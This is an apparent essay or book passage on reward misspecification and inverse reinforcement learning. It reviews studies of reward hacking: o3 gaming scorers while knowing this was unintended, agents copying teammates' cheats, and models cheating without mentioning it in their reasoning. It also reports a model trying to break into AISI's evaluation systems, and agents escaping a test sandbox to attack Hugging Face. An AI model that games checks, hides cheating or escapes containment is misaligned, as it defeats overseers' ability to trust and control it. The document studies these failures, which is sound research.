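A weak learner may never get past the second row, but a stronger one tries more routes and finds the shorter one, which gains 4 points of written reward and loses 46 points of true return. A designer who checked on the robot halfway through training would have seen both numbers rising.

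### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of the claim. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on a true reward they had not used in training. The tasks were steering self-driving cars through human traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

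The rewards contained three kinds of error:

- **Wrong weights:** the reward has the right features but balances them badly, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too little.
- **Wrong concept:** the reward uses a different measure of the same idea, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time.
- **Too narrow a scope:** the reward measures the right thing in only part of the environment, such as speed near one junction instead of on all roads.

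Pan and colleagues made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true return fell as the agents got stronger with five of the nine rewards.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | True return fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

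Nine rewards are too few to rank the kinds of error, but the pattern fits the study of simulated arms, where many different weights produced the same behaviour.

The clearest case is a motorway that cars join from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine can drive at 25, which raises the average speed of all ten cars to 22.5 and cuts those nine journeys to 40 seconds. But if the stopped car's journey then takes ten minutes, including the wait, the average journey rises to 96 seconds.

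In the experiment, small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop the car. The behaviour changed at a particular network size, where the proxy return rose sharply and the true return fell sharply. Pan and colleagues found four such shifts, which they call phase transitions. A developer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of the change.

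Most of the flawed rewards would also have passed a simple check for correlation with the true reward. Across 30 runs of the same agent, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation in most cases, and it remained high after training, though lower than near the start. Only the motorway reward based on average speed had a negative correlation with the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already approved. They wanted the detector to score bad policies higher than acceptable ones, but each detector in their main results did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task. Guessing would give 50%.

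### How far the result goes

Network size is only a rough measure of strength, so the researchers also tested three other ways of making agents stronger. With one Riverraid reward, longer training first raised both the proxy and true returns, then lowered the true return, although their summary lists no such decline for that reward as networks grew. Finer control over acceleration reduced the traffic agents' true return but left their proxy return about the same. More virus testing gave the COVID agents better information but slightly reduced their true return.

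Greater strength also helped in one case. In Riverraid, a proxy reward rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew the plane better and it survived longer, which earned more proxy reward and also raised the score because the plane passed more checkpoints.

In two other cases, the loss depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the public might resent rules imposed before an outbreak is visible. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The extra insulin cost more than it saved,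 though a patient with good insurance might still prefer the larger network.

The experiment therefore shows that a stronger agent can do more harm with the same reward, sometimes abruptly. It can't show how often this happens with rewards that designers write in good faith, because Pan and colleagues made theirs flawed on purpose.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A more careful designer might hope to write a proxy that is safe however strong the agent becomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible if "safe" has a strict meaning. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the agent can raise its proxy return by switching to a policy with a lower true return. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ for which

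J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy return never loses true return.

Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of proxy are unhackable if the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random. One gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to improve. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

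The delivery robot shows why. The owner still values a vase at 50 steps, and the designer now gives a reward of 1 for a delivery that leaves the vase intact and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 2 | 1 |
| Staying still | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | −44 | 0 |
| Long route on one trip in ten, short route on the rest | −39.4 | 0.1 |

With only the first three policies, this proxy is safe because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it fails to distinguish staying still from breaking the vase. The fourth policy picks a route at random before each trip. It earns more proxy reward than staying still because it occasionally delivers without breaking anything, but its true return is almost 40 points lower.

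Changing the proxy's numbers doesn't solve the problem unless they match the true ones. A robot that takes the long route on 44 trips out of 46 and the short route on the other two has an average true return of exactly 0, the same as staying still. If the proxy gives this mixture a higher return than staying still, the robot could break slightly more vases and still earn more proxy reward than by staying still, although its true return would be below 0. If the proxy gives the mixture a lower return, a robot that breaks slightly fewer vases could gain proxy reward by staying still, but it would lose true return.

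The proxy must therefore give the mixture and staying still the same return, which fixes where the return from staying still falls between those of the long and short routes. The proxy return is then the true return multiplied by some number, plus a constant, so it ranks every mixture of the three as the true reward does.

### What restricting the policies changes

The proxy for intact vases becomes safe again if the robot can't choose at random. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. In a finite environment, this result covers all the policies that specify one action per state.

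But a designer can't tell from the proof which proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is safe, but one that also leaves out the bedroom isn't, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

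Some natural restrictions on the set of policies don't avoid the impossibility result. A designer might consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy return, since a good learner should end up with one of those, or only policies with little randomness. The result still holds because each set includes every small variation on some policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the best one for the current reward and a reference policy. This makes a guarantee far easier to obtain, but the guarantee doesn't cover other policies the agent might follow on the way to the best one.

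Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster and counts policies that no training run would ever reach. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a low return to a robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty, but this doesn't matter because training would never produce that robot.

The theorem implies that nearly every proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls, but not that stronger agents do worse. Whether an agent finds such cases depends on how it searches and when it stops. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

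### Language models and tests

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can check. A coding model, for example, may earn a reward when its code passes a set of tests. This hand-set reward has a single feature, passing the tests, whereas the true objective is code that works.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in a score, which usually call for a different reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for fixing bugs or enforcing the designer's unstated rules. A coding task can have both problems if its tests accept code that doesn't work and the agent is able to alter the tests.

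The evaluation organisation METR found both kinds of behaviour when it tested OpenAI's model o3. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks the model gamed the scoring in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks, which may have made loopholes easier to find, but those tasks may also have been harder.

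People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. These participants also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR gave o3 no reward for its scores, so these tests couldn't have taught it to cheat. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, on tasks much like these. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, which had no concept of a race, o3 could identify a cheat as unintended. After it proposed one, METR asked ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time.

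When METR asked o3 to use only methods the designer probably intended, o3 still planned to cheat on one task in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 under the original instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reproduces these figures. The difference is too small to show that the request made o3 more likely to plan to cheat.

A stronger agent may understand the true objective and still pursue the proxy. METR's staff had the impression that o3 did this more often than earlier models, but they hadn't measured it.

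### What training adds

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They built eight settings, most unrelated to coding. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording a sale that didn't count. In another, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones.

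The researchers tested four pairs of openly available models. Developers had trained the second model in each pair from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed the specification more often, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models trained this way.

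This could mean that reinforcement learning teaches models gaming or that it makes them capable of it. Some results favour the first explanation. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, compared with 43% in the others. Developers had trained all four second models on tasks that included mathematics and coding problems.

 Ability matters too, though. In the more complicated settings, some of the first models couldn't get far enough to cheat.

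Letting a model reason longer is a cleaner test of strength, because its training stays the same. All six models in this test gamed the specification more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. More reasoning seems to make specification gaming slightly more likely on average, a much weaker effect than that of training.

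A flawed check can cause harm beyond the task it scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewarding models for some kinds of cheating led to worse behaviour elsewhere, including sabotage of code and of oversight.

### Cheating that spreads without training

Agents can also learn specification gaming from each other. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce small models that cheated, then had them work with stronger models. The stronger models began to cheat after reading the small models' code and shared notes.

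In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this on a larger scale, with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid didn't train any of the models, so the experiments measure the effect of seeing others cheat, not the effect of a reward. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

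Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it had seen.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with no earlier work to look at, told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
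| After an AI reviewer had checked a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a sign that cheating is allowed and a working example. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, but many copied it even when it was marked as rejected.

Stronger models weren't consistently more susceptible. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

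Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The amount of cheating also depended heavily on the problem. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents where honest agents stayed silent, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents within three more rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### Newer models that cheat less

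The newest models were not among the worst for specification gaming in results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, which suggests that strength is not the main cause. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

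| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact order at the top is uncertain because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between the top models and the two at the bottom.

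The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion with cybersecurity tasks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, but that more capable models didn't try more often.

### Better rewards, other training or different tests

Developers may have improved the rewards. When they find a model exploiting a faulty test during training, they can repair the test so the exploit no longer earns reward. METR recommends this over punishing the model, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list it among the methods already in use. If such repairs explain the low rates, the original claim still holds, because stronger agents would still exploit the old rewards. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results can't show which rewards were used to train them.

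Other parts of training probably matter too. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to training techniques, including training meant to make models follow people's intentions. Two quite different sets of tests support this view. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude models, and Gray Swan found the same order among newer models from the same two developers.

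Every model in Gray Swan's table faced the same scenarios, so the choice of tests can't by itself explain the gaps between them. It can affect the size of those gaps, and it makes any single rate hard to interpret. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models, some with instructions not to cheat. Without such instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. The two figures count different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. NIST warns that its figures show what its software detected, not how the models really behave.

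Instructions also affected how often models cheated. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them directly, but a model could still behave well in tests that resemble its training and badly elsewhere.

A low rate may also mean that cheating has become harder to see. METR warned in 2025 that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them could teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and that, when asked, they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into its tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one, without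 relying on a monitor's judgement. The resulting count is reliable only for the loopholes the researchers planted.

So far, the evidence that training on flawed checks increases specification gaming is clearer than the evidence that greater strength alone does. Developers can reduce the rate again, at least on tests that outsiders run, but the published rates don't yet show how much of the improvement would carry over to a new kind of task.

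### Rarer cheating can still do more damage

AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if its frequency doesn't, because a more capable model can find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to succeed and eventually used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

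In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, could not affect anything outside its game.

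## Whether demonstrations reveal the reward

Learning from people would avoid the flaws of a written reward if their behaviour contained enough information to work out what they want. Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that it often doesn't, because many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, can explain the same demonstration.

### The same owner in a second house

With a penalty of 1 per step, the owner's walk by the long route showed only that her penalty for a broken vase is at least 4 and that a delivery is worth at least 8 to her. Suppose the robot then works in a second house, where the short route still takes 4 steps but the long one takes 12, so the detour adds 8. Each reward in the table fits the owner's walk in the first house perfectly.

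| Reward | Short route, second house | Long route, second house | Staying still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery 20, vase −5, step −1 | 11 | 8 | 0 | Short route |
| Delivery 20, vase −50, step −1 | −34 | 8 | 0 | Long route |
| Delivery 10, vase −50, step −1 | −44 | −2 | 0 | Staying still |
| Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |

The robot breaks the vase, takes the detour or doesn't move, depending on which reward the software picks. Even a thousand more walks in the first house wouldn't show which reward is right if the owner always took the same route.

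### What unlimited data would settle

A demonstrator who sometimes takes a worse option reveals more, because under a soft policy the frequency of each choice shows how much better it is than the others. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out what an observer could learn from such a demonstrator given unlimited data, and therefore the exact probability π(a | s) of every action a in every state s.

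They proved that the observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, and that exactly one reward then explains the behaviour:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ measures how random the person's choices are, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and v(s) is how much the person expects to gain from state s onwards.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in all. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one value of v(s) for each state.

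The values v(s) remain free because a choice reflects both the immediate reward and whatever the choice leads to. Someone who walks through a doorway may like doorways or may want something on the other side. If the observer sets every v(s) to zero, the reward is λ log π(a | s), which is highest for the actions the person takes most often. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits the behaviour perfectly, although it only restates that behaviour.

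*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to other kinds of evidence. The table gives three of its results, which all assume unlimited data and a correct demonstrator model.

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
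| How often a soft demonstrator takes each action | Potential-based bonuses, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |

Comparisons reveal so much in this result partly because people can compare both single steps and whole trips. The result also assumes that we know exactly how the chance of a mistaken answer depends on the difference in reward. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show which option is better but not by how much.

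### When the ambiguity is harmless

Not knowing the exact reward matters little if the robot works in the environment where people gave the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all the kinds of evidence they studied are enough to find an optimal policy there. The exception is error-free comparisons, which can be insufficient when actions have uncertain outcomes.

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in a new one. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 4 for one and −4 for the other leads to the same behaviour as 0 for both, because the averages are equal. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages are 3.2 and 0, and the two rewards may favour different actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the new environment changes the probabilities, for any values we choose for the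 actions, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce those values.

That proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Many IRL methods use rewards that depend only on the state and the action, but these have a similar problem with potential-based bonuses. Suppose the software has learned a reward that adds 3 for pushing forward at a doorway and subtracts 3 for going back through it or finishing the delivery. In the original house, the additions and subtractions cancel, so the reward passes every test. If someone then locks the door, each push still adds 3, with a penalty of 1, so the best policy is to push at the locked door forever. The formula of Ng, Harada and Russell avoids this because its bonus depends on the state the robot reaches.

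Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, for example that not buying a car is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions are the same whichever of the possible rewards is true, so an economist can sometimes answer a question about a new policy without knowing the true reward.

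### One walk, two explanations

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

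Here are two explanations of the owner's walk in the first house.

| What the owner wants | How she chooses | Short route | Long route | Staying still | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery 10, step −1, vase −5 | Takes the option with the highest return | 1 | 2 | 0 | Long route |
| Delivery −10, step 1, vase 5 | Takes the option with the lowest return | −1 | −2 | 0 | Long route |

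Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every house, so watching the owner in other houses can't show which explanation is right. But a robot that adopted the reversed reward and pursued it competently would wander forever, breaking vases and never delivering anything.

Nobody would believe the second explanation, but in other cases both explanations are plausible. The owner may want to protect the vase, or she may not care about it and not know that the short route exists. If she doesn't care, a robot that knows the short route should take it.

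Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, fails in two ways. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner.

Changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the signs adds very little to a program, so the reversed owner is about as simple as the real one. Some empty explanations are also among the simplest, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the owner's behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. One is that she wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. Another is that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does.

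Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. The claim that the true explanation is much longer is a conjecture, but the result about the reversed owner doesn't depend on it. Both claims depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character.

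People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and that IRL needs some too. Even a weak assumption, such as "people seldom choose the worst option available", rules out the reversed owner. The standard demonstrator models also rule her out, so the argument shows that part of what IRL learns about a person comes from the designer's assumptions, not that IRL fails in practice.

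### Small errors about how people choose

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard demonstrator models are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to improve them by adding particular biases by hand or learning the models from data. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward.

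An owner takes the long route on nine trips out of ten. If the designer assumes that α, her reliability in picking the better option, is 1, he infers that she values the vase at 6.2 steps. If he assumes that α is 0.5, he infers a value of 8.4 steps, because the difference in value between the two routes must be twice as large to produce the same choices. The detour in the second house adds 8 steps, so the robot breaks the vase if the designer assumes α = 1 and spares it if he assumes α = 0.5.

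Tiny differences in behaviour can also matter. With α = 1, an owner who takes the short route once in a hundred trips appears to value the vase at 8.6, and one who takes it once in a thousand at 10.9. Their choices differ on fewer than 1% of trips, but the robot would treat their vases differently if a detour added 10 steps.

Errors about patience bias the inference more systematically. Suppose the owner values a delivery at 10 and refuses to break the vase, but discounts later rewards by 10% per step. Like the robot with the same discount factor, she stays still. An observer who assumes that she doesn't discount will conclude that a delivery is worth at most 8 steps to her. More data from the same house would only make him more confident in this wrong conclusion.

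Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the question in general. They count a demonstrator model as robust to a given error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true one. They use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable because a reward can be far from its double, which ranks policies the same way, and a very small reward is close to its negative, which ranks them in reverse.

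They conclude that very mild errors in the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The typical error with real people may be much smaller. They also note that a designer who only wants the robot to imitate an expert doesn't need the inferred reward to match the expert's real aims, as long as the imitation is good. This sensitivity to modelling errors matters mainly to designers who want to use IRL to learn what people value.

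### Demonstrations in several environments

One response is to watch people in more than one place. Suppose the owner follows the soft model with α = 1. In the first house she takes the long route about 7.4 times as often as the short one. Since log 7.4 is about 2, w = 4c + 2, where c is the penalty for each step. In the second house, where the detour adds 8 steps, she takes the short route 7.4 times as often as the long one, so w = 8c − 2. The only solution to both equations is c = 1 and w = 6. How often she stays still then determines the value of a delivery.

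Cao and colleagues proved a general version. If two people have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments or discount factors, an observer who knows exactly how both behave can identify that reward, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that both people follow the soft model and that the observer knows how random their choices are and how each environment works.

How much the two houses differ matters in practice. If the detour in the second house added 5 steps instead of 8, the observer could still solve for c, but any error in the measured frequencies would distort the estimate four times as much. Cao and colleagues note that this matters for their theorem too, because observers always have to estimate behaviour from limited data.

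A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. A person in the same position may act differently with two steps left than with twenty, which helps the observer separate what she enjoys now from what she is working towards. To use a deadline this way, Cao and colleagues assume that the reward doesn't change over time, that the observer knows the reward at the deadline, and that the person's actions can lead to a wide enough range of states.

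Varied environments deal well with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but not with the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found. The calculation for the two houses works only because the soft model is correct and α is known.

### Working with every reward that fits

A designer can also keep the whole feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations, instead of choosing one reward. If the model of the demonstrator is correct, the true reward is in the set. The robot still has to decide how to act, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to do so. The robot can use an arbitrary reward from the set, choose the behaviour that does best under the worst-case reward, or use the average of the rewards.

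Picking any reward often fails in new environments. The other two methods need a limit on how large rewards can be, and the limit can determine the answer. Suppose a delivery is worth 20 and we know from the owner's walk that w is at least 4. In the second house, the short route is worth 16 − w and the long one is worth 8.

| Largest vase penalty allowed | Most the robot can lose by taking the short route | Most it can lose by taking the long route | Average penalty, if all are equally likely | Choice under both methods |
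|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Short route |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 | Long route |

The owner's walk gives no information about the limit, yet the limit decides whether the vase survives.

Lazzati and Metelli found a related bias in the usual way of averaging, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They redefined the range of rewards to give every policy the same weight, and derived a simple formula for the average of the feasible set. For an expert who always takes the best action, the average reward is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. For a soft demonstrator, it is log π(a | s).

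The second formula is the reward that Rawat and Rust call trivial. A robot that maximises either average therefore tries to repeat the expert's actions, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge. In one simulation, they reversed the controls in the new environment, so that pressing right moved the agent left. The average reward still favoured pressing right in the squares where the expert had done so.

Their method assumes a known demonstrator model and needs only recorded demonstrations. It provably finds a policy that is optimal under the true reward in the original environment, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new one, where the average is a compromise among rewards that may disagree completely. Without other information, repeating the expert's behaviour may be a sensible default, but it gives up much of the reason for inferring a reward.

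### Demonstrators who are not experts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible one. It doesn't need an expert or a formula for how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator, the method finds the rewards under which the shortfall stays within the limit, then keeps only those that pass for everyone.

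Suppose that in the first house one person takes the long route and another takes the short one, and the designer knows that neither choice is more than 3 points worse than the best. The choice of the long route implies that w is at least 1, and the choice of the short route implies that w is at most 7. The detour in the second house adds 8 steps, so the robot should take the short route there, and the designer can conclude this without knowing which person chose better. If the limit should have been 5 points instead of 3, however, w could be as high as 9, and the designer could not tell which route the robot should take in the second house.

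Kim and colleagues proved that adding people never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, as long as the limits are correct. They also proved that if people's mistakes are varied enough, the set can shrink to rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if nobody comes close to following it. The ambiguity that an optimal demonstrator would leave still remains. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set. The method therefore also needs a policy that the designer knows is worse than the demonstrators, and it picks the reward that most separates that policy from the demonstrators.

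In a test of the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. The test measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted a single reward to pooled data in which most demonstrators missed most of the shortcuts.

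In a second test, a language model learned from five demonstrators to judge arithmetic solutions. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools correctly. The model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version. The demonstrators in both tests were programs. With real people, the designer would rarely know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error, which is how designers usually set reward weights.

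*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about a demonstrator who is still learning, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who watches thrillers from the first day may love thrillers or may like all films equally, and the assumption holds in either case.

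The stronger assumption is that the person follows the soft model, using estimates of each option's value that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the values from how often the person chooses each option. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices would make it about ten times smaller. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the total value of each action and would still have to separate the immediate reward from it.

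The proof requires the observer to know how random the person's choices are and the person to try every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the soft model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. They also leave open whether an observer can predict such a learner's eventual choice probabilities with similar accuracy.

### Assumptions about people or weights

A rough assumption about people is often easier to get right than a set of weights. The assumption that people usually prefer the better option applies to driving, cooking and carrying packages, but the weights differ from task to task. A rough assumption is also enough for a robot that does a familiar task in a familiar place, because many rewards lead to the same good behaviour there. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching an expert's totals doesn't even require the expert to choose well.

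For a new environment, the designer has to know much more: how reliably the owner chooses, how patient she is and whether she knew about the short route. The examples above show that a modest error in any of these can change what the robot does. There is little reason to think that designers can judge these things better than they can judge how many steps a vase is worth.

Their mistakes are also harder to notice. A designer who sets the delivery reward too low sees the robot standing still, but one who misjudges the owner's patience gets a reward that fits every demonstration, and the error appears only when the robot is moved to a different house. People can read and dispute a vase penalty of 5, but few owners could say whether α should be 1 or 0.5.

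For the second house, it would be simpler to ask the owner whether she would walk eight extra steps to save the vase. Her answer could also be mistaken, but it addresses the choice the robot has to make. More identical walks through the first house can't settle that choice.

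## How hand-set and learned rewards compare in use

A learned reward can be useful even if nobody can tell whether it is the demonstrator's real one. An engineer mainly needs to know whether it makes a machine behave better than a hand-set reward would. Several teams have tested this by trying both kinds in the same system.

### Three years of tuning or three kilometres of driving

Crusher is a self-driving vehicle built for rough country with ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner searches for the path with the lowest total cost over a map that gives every patch of ground a cost (a negative reward). Turning sensor readings into costs is the hard part, because it means deciding, for example, how much vegetation Crusher should push through to avoid a small ditch.

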